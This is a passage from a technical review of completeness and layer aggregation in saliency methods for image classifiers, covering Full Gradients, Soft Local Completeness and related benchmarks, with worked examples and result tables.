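The exact total is now one target among many. Without the smoothness and sparsity terms, the weighted loss gives each input of "x₁ AND x₂" a score of p/2, for a total of p, so the total depends on how often the masks show each input. For each image, Weiss Haddad and colleagues choose p from values between 0.2 and 0.8, using the one for which the network's predictions vary most.

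They also give an image for which no map can satisfy every condition, showing two copies of the same bird side by side. The response is 0.9999 for the whole image, 0.9992 for the left half alone and 0.9955 for the right half alone. Fitting the weighted loss to just these three regions would give each half about 0.75, for a total of about 1.5, although a probability can't exceed 1. The method's actual map highlights both birds, which a reader would probably find more useful than a map that highlights only one.

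### Its results, and how closely they follow from its loss

Weiss Haddad and colleagues compared the method with 14 others, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs for the main tests. The table gives the areas under the deletion and insertion curves, in percent, for DenseNet201, a convolutional network, and ViT-S, a small vision transformer. The second row is a variant that, for each image, keeps the map from the optimisation with the largest difference between insertion and deletion scores.

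| Method | DenseNet201 deletion (lower is better) | DenseNet201 insertion (higher is better) | ViT-S deletion | ViT-S insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Local Completeness | 9.12 | 60.53 | 12.47 | 66.51 |
| Variant that selects maps by the test | 9.39 | 65.79 | 12.27 | 70.31 |
| Best other method in each column | 10.36 | 59.69 | 14.86 | 60.80 |

Because the variant selects maps partly by their insertion scores, its gain of four to five points on insertion is hard to count as evidence of a better explanation. A third variant tunes p on 1,000 images using the same difference. The plain version doesn't use the test scores, and it still beat every other method in the table. But on ResNet-50, three methods, including Integrated Gradients, had better deletion scores.

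Even the plain version is fitted to something very like the deletion and insertion tests. Its loss uses the class probability for images with black patches, and the tests use the same probability for images with blacked-out pixels. A map fitted to 1,000 such images should therefore do well on these tests. If black patches confuse the network for reasons unrelated to the missing evidence, that error will affect both the loss and the tests.

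The resemblance can't explain everything, because an older method called RISE also runs the network on randomly masked images and scores much lower. RISE averages the masks, weighted by the class score. Its insertion scores were 52.99 on DenseNet201 and 57.93 on ViT-S, well below those of Soft Local Completeness. Fitting the totals apparently makes better use of this kind of data than averaging does.

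Tests that damage the image in other ways are a more independent check. Two such tests start from a blurred image and sharpen the highest-scored areas first, one measuring the network's accuracy and the other its confidence. The plain version led on both with ViT-S. With DenseNet201, it led on confidence, at 77.72 against 76.25 for the best other method, but trailed on accuracy, at 77.79 against 78.92.

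On FunnyBirds, which avoids blacked-out pixels, the method had the highest overall score with both models. With ResNet-50 it scored 0.78 and the runner-up 0.73. With ViT-B, a larger vision transformer, it scored 0.88 and the runner-up 0.87. In the single-deletion test, where 0.5 means no correlation, the method scored highest with ResNet-50 but reached only 0.60. With ViT-B it scored 0.77, below RISE at 0.79.

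The method was not the best when the researchers compared maps with human outlines of the object. With ResNet-50, its average overlap was 0.56, against 0.66 for Deep Integrated Explanations, which integrates gradients over a network's internal layers. With ViT-S, it was 0.52, against 0.68 for the best method. Weiss Haddad and colleagues reply that the network may not rely on the whole object, which is close to Khakzar and colleagues' objection to overlap tests.

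The paper's ablations, which change one setting at a time, give only mixed support for requiring correct totals. On ViT-S, increasing the number of masks from 10 to 1,000 raised the insertion score from 49.16 to 66.10, so checking more parts of the image helped. Running the optimisation for longer should fit those totals more closely, but going from 75 to 1,000 steps improved the deletion score from 13.99 to 12.09 while worsening the insertion score from 68.90 to 66.19.

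## Full gradients: an exact decomposition over inputs and neurons

The methods in the previous section relaxed the requirement of an exact total. Srinivas and Fleuret keep that requirement but assign part of the output to the bias terms of individual neurons, rather than all of it to the inputs. They argue that something like this is unavoidable, because one score per input cannot satisfy both completeness and a second requirement, which they call weak dependence.

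### Weak dependence

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into regions within which no unit switches on or off, and the output in each region is w·x + b, with w and b fixed. Weak dependence requires the scores to depend only on the region's w and b, so that two inputs under the same rule get the same explanation. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation satisfy this requirement. Input × Gradient does not, because its scores change with x within a region.

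Weak dependence conflicts with the usual additive definition of completeness. In a region where f = 3x₁ + x₂ + 2, the output is 9 at (2, 1) and 12 at (3, 1). Weak dependence requires the same scores at both points, so they can't add up to both 9 and 12. A baseline doesn't help, because it subtracts the same number from both totals.

The conflict is less obvious under Srinivas and Fleuret's looser definition, which lets any fixed function recover the output from the map and the input. The published definition requires this function to be the same for all networks. An anonymous reviewer of their paper pointed out that if the function could differ from network to network, it could simply be f, and every map would count as complete.

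### Same rule, different ranking

To show what completeness costs, Srinivas and Fleuret use a function with two linear pieces:

- x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1
- 3x₁ + x₂ when both inputs are above 1

Elsewhere the function is zero. The points (1.5, 1.5), (2, 2) and (4, 4) are all in the second piece, where the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. With a zero baseline, the Integrated Gradients path crosses both pieces. For (4, 4), a quarter of the path is in the first piece and three quarters are in the second, so x₁ gets 4 × (1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 3) = 10 and x₂ gets 6. For (1.5, 1.5), two thirds of the path is in the first piece, so x₁ gets 2.5 and x₂ gets 3.5, which makes x₂ the more important input.

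A reviewer objected that this function is not continuous, so no ReLU network can compute it. But the ranking reverses at the same place for x₂ + 2·ReLU(x₁ − 1), which is continuous and uses a single ReLU unit.

| Input | Integrated Gradients, two-piece function | Integrated Gradients, x₂ + 2·ReLU(x₁ − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (2.5, 3.5) | (1, 1.5) |
| (2, 2) | (4, 4) | (2, 2) |
| (4, 4) | (10, 6) | (6, 4) |
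| Gradient at all three inputs | (3, 1) | (2, 1) |

Srinivas and Fleuret call such reversals counter-intuitive. But the two inputs don't interact in the continuous function, so each score is exactly the change in output when that input moves from zero to its value. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1.5 adds only 1 to the output, because the first unit of the increase has no effect. The scores correctly measure each input's share of the output and the gradient correctly measures the output's sensitivity, so the reversal is a problem only for someone who expects one number to measure both.

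A reviewer of Srinivas and Fleuret's paper was not convinced that weak dependence is desirable, and noted that it can make explanations jump when an input crosses from one region to the next. For example, the gradient of ReLU(x − 10) is 0 at x = 9.99 and 1 at x = 10.01, although the output rises by only 0.01. The Integrated Gradients attribution with a zero baseline rises from 0 to 0.01, the same as the output.

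### A gap in the proof

The proof that the two properties conflict relies on there being more parameters than scores. Within one region, the linear rule for D inputs has D + 1 parameters, which determine the D scores under weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret infer that two different rules must share the same scores. If so, no fixed function could recover both rules' outputs, since two different linear rules can't agree throughout a region.

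The inference fails as it stands, because one number can encode two numbers. Take a model with one input, f = wx + b, where w = 0.31 and b = 0.27. Alternating the digits of w and b gives a score of 0.3217. Anyone who knows how the score was made can recover w and b from it and calculate the output for any x. The score is also constant throughout the region, so it satisfies both definitions. One-to-one maps exist between spaces of any two dimensions above zero, but they are discontinuous when the dimensions differ (nLab, *topological invariance of dimension*).

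Digit-mixing is discontinuous. Lowering w from 0.31 to 0.30999 lowers the score from 0.3217 to about 0.3208, roughly 90 times the change in w, and the jump barely shrinks as w gets closer to 0.31. If the scores must change continuously with the parameters, the counting argument works. A theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer implies that a continuous map from D + 1 dimensions to D must send at least two points to the same place, which rules out all encodings like digit-mixing. Continuity is a mild condition for scores that people are supposed to read, but Srinivas and Fleuret do not list it among their assumptions.

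Plain gradients don't determine a model's output. The models 3x + 1 and 3x + 2 have the same gradient everywhere but different outputs. Subtracting the output at a baseline cancels these constants, but it may not do so when the baseline and the input lie in different regions. For example, ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2) both have gradient 0 at a baseline of x = 0 and gradient 1 at x = 3, yet the first rises by 2 between those points and the second by 1. So even the gradients at both points don't determine the difference in output. Srinivas and Fleuret exempt networks without biases and inputs that share a region with their baseline.

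Srinivas's doctoral thesis, *Gradient-based Methods for Deep Model Interpretability* (2021), states the result more narrowly, as a proof that gradient-based saliency methods cannot satisfy completeness. This is true of the gradient at x alone, but not of Integrated Gradients, which is complete relative to a baseline.

### An alternative that drops completeness

Taimeskhanov and Garreau also find that completeness conflicts with reasonable requirements, so they give it up. Besides the contradiction for constant functions described earlier, they show that completeness with a baseline conflicts with a local version of the dummy axiom, which gives a score of zero to any input that has no effect near the point being explained. Suppose a model outputs 1 when x₁ is at least 0 and 0 otherwise, and the baseline is negative. At x₁ = 5, small changes to the input have no effect, so the local axiom requires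 every score to be zero, but completeness requires the scores to add up to 1.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only one of the main axioms, linearity. They start with functions simple enough that a user can decide directly what the scores should be. Each function equals 1 inside a rectangular box and 0 outside it. For example, with two inputs between 0 and 1, the box might cover values of x₁ from a to b and x₂ from c to d. One natural choice gives x₁ a score of d − c if x₁ lies between a and b, and zero otherwise. The score is large when the box covers most of the range of x₂, because whether a point falls inside then depends mostly on x₁.

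A weighted sum of small boxes can approximate any continuous function, and linearity turns the boxes' scores into scores for the sum. If small changes to the model also make only small changes to the scores, then shrinking the boxes gives

φ₁ = ∫₀¹ f(x₁, y) dy and φ₂ = ∫₀¹ f(y, x₂) dy.

Each score, known in statistics as partial dependence, is the average output when one input keeps its value and the other ranges evenly from 0 to 1. For 3x₁ + x₂ + 2 at (1, 0.5), the scores are 5.5 and 4, both of which include the constant 2. They sum to 9.5, but the output is 5.5, so this choice violates completeness. It also violates the dummy axiom, because for the constant function f = 2 both inputs get a score of 2 although neither has any effect.

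Other choices of boxes give other methods. For a linear model without a constant, one choice gives the weights wᵢ and another gives the products wᵢxᵢ. The framework makes the user's assumptions explicit but doesn't determine which are right. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest choosing boxes that do well on a stated test, and they work out the best choices for one such test, on linear models whose important features are already known.

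They also give a formula for ReLU networks that evaluates each region's linear rule at the region's centre of mass and takes a weighted sum of the results. The constant b in each rule is the sum of the bias terms from every layer, each multiplied by the weights on its active paths to the output. Full gradients keep these products separate.

### Deriving the decomposition

As with the bias-free networks of Hesse and colleagues, a ReLU network without bias terms satisfies f(kx) = k f(x) for every positive k. Differentiating both sides with respect to k and setting k = 1 gives

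f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ.

Bias terms break this relation because they stay the same when the input doubles. Srinivas and Fleuret restore it by treating each bias bⱼ as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. Multiplying the real inputs and the extra inputs by k now multiplies the output by k. The same differentiation gives

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ × ∂f/∂bⱼ.

The derivative ∂f/∂bⱼ measures how fast the output changes as neuron j's bias rises. The backward pass that computes the input gradients can also compute these derivatives. The formula holds wherever the gradients exist, which is at every input except those exactly on a kink.

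The function f = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ − 1) has two ReLU units. At (x₁, x₂) = (3, 2), the first unit outputs 2 and the second outputs 1, so f = 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Raising x₂ lowers the first unit's output and raises the second's, so the gradient of f with respect to x₂ is −2 + 1 = −1.

| Component | Value | Gradient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| x₂ | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Bias of the first unit | 1 | 2 | 2 |
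| Bias of the second unit | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Total | | | 5 |

Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives (6, −3) instead. Those scores add up to 3, the difference between the output of 5 and the baseline output of 2. Full gradients account for all 5 without a baseline, but attribute only 4 to the inputs.

At (5, 2), both units are still on, so the gradients and the bias contributions are the same as before. The output rises to 9 because the contribution of x₁ rises from 6 to 10. Numbers that stay constant within a region cannot add up to an output that changes there, so full gradients satisfy weak dependence only if they consist of the input gradients, (2, −1), and not their products with the inputs. They then satisfy completeness only in a looser sense, since the gradients must be multiplied by the inputs to recover the output.

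Escaping the impossibility result also doesn't require a number for every neuron. In the example, the two bias contributions sum to 1, and the numbers 2, −1 and 1 are enough to calculate the output anywhere in the region. Srinivas and Fleuret keep the bias contributions separate because, they suggest, neuron scores can capture the importance of groups of pixels. A bicycle remains recognisable if one pixel is missing but not if a whole wheel is, so the scores of single pixels are a poor guide to the importance of the wheel.

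However, a bias contribution is an odd measure of a neuron's importance. A neuron with zero bias scores zero even if the network relies on it heavily. The contributions also depend on how the network computes its function. The earlier networks ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)), which has its bias in the second layer, and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)), which has it in the first, are equivalent. At (3, 1), both decompositions give 3 and −1 to the inputs and −1 to the bias, but they assign that −1 to neurons in different layers.

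Treating biases as inputs was not new in 2019. A reviewer of Srinivas and Fleuret's paper listed several earlier works, including the DeepLIFT paper by Shrikumar and colleagues, that had noted that this makes Input × Gradient complete. The reviewer considered the extension to other kinds of network original, but was less sure that the decomposition was useful by itself. By the reviewer's argument, a list of every neuron's activation could also count as an "explanation" of the output, though few people would want such a list.

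### Implicit biases

Many networks use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. For such a function σ, Srinivas and Fleuret draw the tangent at the unit's current input z and treat its intercept as an implicit bias:

σ(z) = σ′(z) × z + b_σ, so b_σ = σ(z) − σ′(z) × z.

For ReLU, the intercept is always zero. For the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, the output at z = 2 is about 0.881 and the slope is about 0.105. The slope times z accounts for 0.210 of the output, and the remaining 0.671 is the implicit bias. Multiplying each implicit bias by the derivative of f with respect to that unit's output gives its contribution to the total.

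The result is exact mainly by definition, because Srinivas and Fleuret count any quantity the input gradient leaves out as an implicit bias. Unlike a true bias term, this implicit bias, b_σ, changes with the input. A network of smooth units generally has no linear regions, in which case weak dependence imposes no constraint.

Batch normalisation, a common type of layer, produces implicit biases even in ReLU networks. During use, it subtracts a stored mean μ from each value, divides by a stored standard deviation s, multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β:

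y = γ(z − μ)/s + β = (γ/s) × z − γμ/s + β.

The term −γμ/s doesn't depend on the input, so it acts as a bias, although the network has no parameter with that value. With μ = 5, s = 2 and γ = 1, it equals −2.5. Srinivas and Fleuret found that in practical networks such implicit biases were often much larger than the explicit ones, so leaving them out would make the total wrong.

Engineers often merge a batch normalisation layer into the layer before it, which leaves the network's function unchanged. The total of the contributions also stays the same, because the merged bias contributes the sum of the separate parts. But a map that takes absolute values before adding can change. If two parts contribute 3 and −2.5, the map shows 5.5 before merging and 0.5 after.

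Idiap's reference code, *Full-Gradient Saliency Maps* (2019), checks the total automatically when a user loads a network. An implicit bias that the code missed would show up as a completeness error. An exact total is therefore useful for finding mistakes in the calculation, whatever its value as an explanation.

### Saturation without a baseline

In the earlier saturation example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, Input × Gradient gives x a score of 0 and Integrated Gradients gives it 1. The function has two bias terms, the outer 1 and the 1 inside the ReLU. The ReLU is off at x = 2, so full gradients assign 1 to the outer bias and 0 to both the inner bias and x.

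Srinivas and Fleuret prefer this answer because it doesn't depend on a baseline. It accounts for the output but doesn't credit x with switching the unit off. The table shows how the contributions change as x rises.

| x | Output | Contribution of x | Inner bias | Outer bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −1 | 1 |
| 1.01 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

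The contributions in each row add up exactly to the output. Between the second and third rows, the output hardly changes, but the contribution of x drops from 0.99 to 0, the kind of jump that worried the reviewer. Someone who wants to know which input made the output high would learn more from Integrated Gradients here, if zero is a sensible baseline.

Srinivas and Fleuret also see an advantage for full gradients in tests that randomise a network's parameters. Adding a constant to the output leaves every input gradient unchanged, so a gradient map would fail a test that randomised only that constant. Full gradients must change whenever the output changes, because the output can be calculated from them. A picture made from them might still not change noticeably, and a reviewer asked for measurements from an actual test.

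### Turning full gradients into one map

A network with many thousands of neurons has too many bias contributions to read one by one. Convolutional networks offer a way to display them. A convolutional layer applies each of its filters at every position of the image, adding the same bias each time. The gradient differs from position to position, so the contributions of one filter's bias form a small image, called a channel. Srinivas and Fleuret combine all of these with the Input × Gradient map:

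FullGrad map = ψ(x × ∂f/∂x) + Σ over layers Σ over channels ψ(bias contributions),

where ψ takes absolute values, rescales the result linearly to run from 0 to 1, and enlarges it to the size of the photograph. Without ψ, adding up all positions and including every bias would give the output exactly. Each step of ψ breaks that equality.

The first step takes absolute values, which makes evidence against the class look like evidence for it. In the small example, the contributions 6, −2, 2 and −1 become 6, 2, 2 and 1, and their total rises from 5 to 11.

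Rescaling then removes the differences in magnitude between channels. A channel with values 0.2, 0.6 and 1 becomes 0, 0.5 and 1, and so does a channel with values 20, 60 and 100. The second contributed a hundred times as much to the output, but both have the same effect on the map. Srinivas and Fleuret describe the neurons as voting independently on the importance of each location, and report that this gave the sharpest maps.

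Enlarging a 14 by 14 channel to 224 by 224 pixels produces 256 times as many values of roughly the same magnitude, which multiplies the channel's sum by about 256. A channel that already has the photograph's resolution keeps its sum. Finally, the map omits the biases of fully connected layers, because those layers have no spatial positions.

The formula also determines which layers count most, a weighting that the exact decomposition does not imply. VGG-16 has 4,224 convolutional channels, of which 3,072 are in its last six convolutional layers. If ψ rescales each channel separately, as the formula specifies, the input's map is one term among thousands, and most of the terms come from deep layers.

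A reviewer of Srinivas and Fleuret's paper raised two further concerns, about location and sign. A deep neuron responds to a large patch of the photograph, but the map places its score only around the corresponding position. The sign of a bias contribution may also not match the effect of the input at the same position. In the reviewer's example, 10 − ReLU(b − x), raising x raises the output while raising b lowers it. With b = 5 and x = 3, the input contributes 3 and the inner bias contributes −5. Adding both at the position of x gives −2, which wrongly suggests that x lowers the output. Taking absolute values avoids this error but discards the sign.

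### The original experiments

Srinivas and Fleuret first tested the map on ImageNet photographs, using a VGG-16 network with batch normalisation. They blackened the lowest-scored pixels and measured the relative change in the output for the network's most confident class. A smaller change means the map is better at finding unimportant pixels. They chose the lowest-scored pixels because they had already tried blackening the highest-scored ones. For several methods, that changed the output about as much as blackening random pixels did, apparently because scattered black pixels disrupt the network's processing.

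FullGrad produced a smaller change than Integrated Gradients, plain gradients, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The plot on Srinivas and Fleuret's conference poster covers removals of roughly 0.1% to 10% of the pixels. In that range, a map can do well by giving its lowest scores to a small part of the background, even if its scores within the object are poor.

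Another reviewer asked why blackening the lowest-scored pixels wouldn't create the same artificial edges. It can, but removing pixels by a smooth map's scores tends to black out solid patches, which have fewer edges than scattered pixels. Srinivas and Fleuret included random removal to estimate the effect of such artefacts, but it measures only the effect of removing scattered pixels. FullGrad's enlarged deep-layer channels make its map smoother than a gradient map, so some of its advantage could come from creating fewer edges.

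Srinivas and Fleuret next ran remove-and-retrain on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with a nine-layer VGG network. They removed 10% to 90% of the pixels and averaged the results over three runs. FullGrad lowered the retrained networks' accuracy more than Grad-CAM, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and a squared version of SmoothGrad. Song and colleagues later found that blurring alone improves remove-and-retrain results, and their finding applies here too.

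Neither test depends on the total of the scores, but in both, an incomplete map did better than Integrated Gradients, which is complete. Both tests used VGG networks, and a reviewer asked for results on at least one other architecture.

The reviewers also asked what happens when the sign of the evidence matters, so Srinivas and Fleuret added a digit-flipping test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The aim is to turn an 8 into a 3 by deleting the pixels that support "8" and count against "3". A larger change in the log-odds between the two digits is better. They also ran a deletion test on MNIST, blackening the 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the lowest scores. In that test, a smaller change in output is better. For MNIST, the standard FullGrad map took absolute values but skipped the rescaling.

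| Method | Digit flipping (higher is better) | 50% removed (lower is better) | 70% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.41 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.12 |
| Plain gradient | 11.92 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10.81 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.44 |
| FullGrad, absolute values | 8.26 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| FullGrad, signs kept | 12.93 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.63 |

Keeping the signs moved FullGrad from worst to best of the four attribution methods at digit flipping. But its lead over plain gradients is only about 1, while the reported spread of each method's results is about 18. At every level of the deletion test, the version with absolute values did better than the signed version.

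Integrated Gradients did best in the deletion test, but the test suits it unusually well. Most pixels in an MNIST image are already black. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives those pixels a score of exactly zero, and blackening them changes nothing. That would explain the output change of 0 when half the pixels were removed. Srinivas and Fleuret found no such advantage on ImageNet, and they likewise suspect that MNIST's nearly black-and-white images favour the method.

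Each test favoured a different way of processing the same exact decomposition. Keeping the signs helped with digit flipping but hurt deletion on MNIST. On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, only enlarging the channels did worse than the full procedure, and leaving out just the rescaling did not produce an improvement like the one on MNIST. Srinivas and Fleuret advise users to choose the processing based on the evaluation that matters for their application, with experts in the field if possible. A reviewer had pressed them to make this choice prominent, saying that guided backpropagation had misled researchers in some areas of biology and medicine by highlighting false positives.

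Every FullGrad map in these experiments combined bias terms with evidence from several layers, so the results don't show the separate effect of each. Idiap's code contains a variant called Simple FullGrad, which combines the layers' gradients without the bias terms and doesn't satisfy completeness.

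## Does combining layers matter more than an exact total?

Layer aggregation means adding or averaging attribution maps from several layers. The case for it starts from the good results of the FullGrad map. The exact completeness that Sarpong and Commey list for FullGrad applies only to the decomposition behind the map. Because the map keeps information from every convolutional layer, Grabska-Barwińska credits its success to layer aggregation rather than to the exact decomposition.

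This argument works by elimination, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. The FullGrad map is also smoother than a gradient map and draws mostly on deep layers. Either feature could improve its results even if combining layers doesn't help.

### How hidden layers capture groups of pixels

The proposed mechanism is that deeper units respond to groups of pixels that matter together even if no single pixel does, such as a wheel in Srinivas and Fleuret's bicycle example. Srinivas and Fleuret also show a photograph for which the combined map marks out the object satisfactorily but no single intermediate layer's map does.

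A small network shows how this can work. Suppose four pixels belong to a wheel and the network needs to see only one of them. Let s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ and

f = ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1),

which rises to 1 as s reaches 1 and then stays there. When all four pixels equal 1, removing any one of them changes nothing. The gradient is zero, so Input × Gradient gives every pixel a score of 0. The two hidden units output 4 and 3, and the derivatives of f with respect to them are 1 and −1. Multiplying each unit's output by its derivative, a method known as activation × gradient, gives 4 and −3. These add up to 1, the whole output.

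Integrated Gradients can also identify the group, even without using a hidden layer. With a zero baseline, it assigns each pixel 1/4 because the output rises only along the first quarter of the path. So the mechanism explains why methods that use hidden layers could improve on Input × Gradient, but it is a weaker reason to prefer them to Integrated Gradients.

### What adding layers does to the total

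The layers above any given layer form a smaller ReLU network, whose inputs are that layer's activations. The full-gradient formula therefore applies to them as well. Let Aₗ be the sum of the activation × gradient scores at layer l, with the input as layer 0, and let Bₗ be the sum of the bias contributions at layer l. For a network with L layers,

f(x) = Aₗ + Bₗ₊₁ + … + B_L.

Grabska-Barwińska points out that this gives a separate exact decomposition for every layer, and that full gradients are the case l = 0. For the photograph of a gazelle, for example, adding the activation scores of layer 6 to the bias contributions of layers 7 to 16 gives VGG-16's logit of 23.7.

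The earlier network 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ − 1), at (3, 2), has two such decompositions.

| Layer | Scores | Sum | Later bias contributions | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 6, −2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Hidden | 4, 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The two layers' scores add up to 9, although the output is 5, because each layer's scores account for the same output. In general, the scores of n layers add up to n times the output, minus each bias contribution multiplied by the number of included layers below it.

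Averaging avoids the repeated counting. Here the average is 4.5, which differs from the output by 0.5, half of the bias contribution. In a network without bias terms, every layer's scores add up to f(x), and so does their average. Combining layers can therefore preserve an exact total. Keeping that total in an image map also requires preserving the signs, leaving the layers unscaled, and dividing each hidden score among the pixels it covers when enlarging the layer.

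In a network with bias terms, a layer's activation scores can add up to a number far from the output. Grabska-Barwińska's ResNet-50, which uses batch normalisation, gives the gazelle a logit of 18.3, yet the scores at many layers add up to a negative number.

### Hidden activity against bias terms

Grabska-Barwińska used a modified deletion test to assess which hidden-layer scores make the better map. The test removes pixels, starting with the lowest-scored, until the network changes its classification, and records how much of the image's signal has been removed by then. It then repeats this with maps that the same method produced for other photographs. A good map should allow more signal to be removed than these mismatched maps do.

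The comparison with mismatched maps controls for the unearned advantage that smooth maps have in deletion tests. Grabska-Barwińska found that maps combined from several layers had this advantage over single-layer maps.

In VGG-16, activation × gradient beat the bias contributions at every layer. Grabska-Barwińska then rescaled each layer's map to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the maps, adding layers from the top of the network down. Three layers were enough to beat FullGrad, and adding the remaining hidden layers improved the result further. Including the input's scores made the result worse, although those scores are part of the full-gradient decomposition.

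In ResNet-50, by contrast, the penultimate layer alone was the most accurate by the measure that subtracts the effect of mismatched maps. Averaging the top two layers did about as well on that measure and allowed more of the image to be removed overall. Including further layers made the maps slightly worse. Grabska-Barwińska suspects the cause is how ResNet-50 shrinks its layers. It mostly skips positions instead of pooling neighbouring values, which leaves fine-grained artefacts in the maps.

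Two details limit the comparison with FullGrad. Grabska-Barwińska's version combined the bias contributions layer by layer instead of channel by channel, which gave the deep layers less weight. The VGG-16 network also had no batch normalisation, and setting all its biases to zero lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Bias contributions might be more informative in a network that relies more on its biases.

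### Removing the biases from ResNet-50

Grabska-Barwińska tested completeness itself by gradually shrinking ResNet-50's biases to zero while retraining the network to match its original outputs. The bias-free network kept more than 99% of the original's performance. Its logit for the gazelle was 20.2, and the activation scores added up to exactly 20.2 at every layer.

The maps that kept their signs improved in most layers. Grabska-Barwińska's explanation is that biases let a network represent positive evidence with negative scores. For example, a network can pass on a value x between 0 and 10 by computing 10 − ReLU(10 − x). At x = 7, the hidden unit outputs 3 and the gradient of the output with respect to it is −1, so it scores −3, and the later bias of 10 brings the output to 7. Without biases, the network would have to use something like ReLU(x), whose score is 7.

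The best maps, which came from the top two layers, did not improve. For maps of absolute values, the typical difference at the top layer was zero. Grabska-Barwińska concludes that "completeness is not essential for interpretability", and later that it "has little impact on interpretability".

The experiment supports the narrower claim that making the scores complete did not improve the best maps available from this network. An improvement was unlikely because the maps from the top two layers were very similar before and after the change. In the lower layers, the maps changed a lot, and the signed maps were better when the scores were complete. Retraining changed the network's weights as well as the total, so the new weights could have caused that improvement.

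Comparing layers within the bias-free network is more informative because they all have the same exact total, so completeness cannot explain differences in quality between their signed maps. Adding lower layers to the top ones still made the combined map worse, though less so than in the original network.

### Other ways to combine layers

In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) compared single layers with weighted combinations of all layers. They introduced NormGrad, which measures how strongly each position in a layer contributes to the gradient of the network's weights. A "selective" version keeps only positive products of activation and gradient before measuring their overall size.

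They used the pointing game, in which a map succeeds if its highest score falls on the object. The table gives percent accuracy on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs of everyday scenes.

| Method | ResNet-50, best single layer | ResNet-50, best combination | VGG-16, best single layer | VGG-16, best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 90.2 | 91.2 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Selective NormGrad | 87.4 | 88.7 | 86.0 | 86.8 |
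| NormGrad | 84.6 | 83.5 | 81.9 | 81.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 90.3 | 90.5 | 86.6 | 80.6 |
| Guided backpropagation | 82.3 | 81.0 | 75.8 | 74.4 |

Combining layers helped activation × gradient and selective NormGrad on both networks. The gains were larger on a difficult subset with small objects and several classes, where activation × gradient rose from 74.5% to 77.4% on VGG-16. Most other methods got worse on at least one network.

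The results also depended on how the layers were weighted and combined. Rebuffi and colleagues tried four weighting schemes, each as a sum and as a product of the layers' maps, and the table reports the best result. For activation × gradient, the best combination was always a product, which need not preserve any total. A plain average raised the method's accuracy by 0.6 points on ResNet-50 and lowered it by 0.6 points on VGG-16. Grabska-Barwińska found the reverse, with VGG-16 benefiting from all its layers and ResNet-50 from only two. The studies used different tests and scaled the layers differently, so we can't draw a general rule from them about which networks benefit.

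*Winsor-CAM* (Wall, Wang et al., 2025) combines Grad-CAM maps from every convolutional layer. It weights each layer by its average gradient, but limits unusually large weights so that a few layers cannot dominate. On DenseNet121, the overlap with human outlines rose from 39.0% for ordinary Grad-CAM to 46.8%. The insertion score rose from 0.623 to 0.656, and the deletion score, for which lower is better, fell from 0.242 to 0.197.

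These figures overstate what a user could expect, because Wall and colleagues used the test results to choose the limit separately for each image. Their comparison with FullGrad is fairer because it uses fixed limits. Even the worst of these beat FullGrad on every measure, so how a method weights the layers can matter more than whether it includes them all.

Idiap's Simple FullGrad leaves out the bias terms, so comparing it with FullGrad could directly test their value. Its documentation gives no scores, but *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab, 2020) tested a similar map on VGG-16. That map scored 64.1% in the pointing game, against 58.4% for FullGrad, which suggests that the bias terms are dispensable. Combining layers also added little, since the same kind of gradient map scored 63.9% at the last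 layer alone and 65.4% one block earlier.

### FullGrad in a later benchmark

Weiss Haddad and colleagues compared FullGrad and other methods with Soft Local Completeness, and the results are a problem for any simple version of the aggregation argument. The table compares FullGrad with Integrated Gradients, which is complete and uses only the input layer, and with Grad-CAM, which uses a single deep layer. The first four rows give percentages for DenseNet201 on ImageNet photographs, and the last gives the overall FunnyBirds score for ResNet-50.

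| Test | FullGrad | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 37.62 | 44.08 | 57.95 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 15.26 | 11.20 | 13.04 |
| Insertion minus deletion (higher is better) | 22.37 | 32.88 | 44.91 |
| Lowest-scored pixels removed first (higher is better) | 44.66 | 51.99 | 68.54 |
| FunnyBirds (higher is better) | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

FullGrad had the smallest gap between insertion and deletion of all the methods tested on DenseNet201. It also did worse than both rivals when the lowest-scored pixels were removed first, which is the order Srinivas and Fleuret used in the ImageNet test that FullGrad won. Their test used VGG-16 and concentrated on the first few percent of pixels, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. Together they show that FullGrad's advantage in that test does not carry over to every network and measure.

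On FunnyBirds, FullGrad beat Integrated Gradients, and Grad-CAM was slightly ahead of both. That test avoids blacked-out pixels but also uses a different network, so either change could explain why FullGrad did better.

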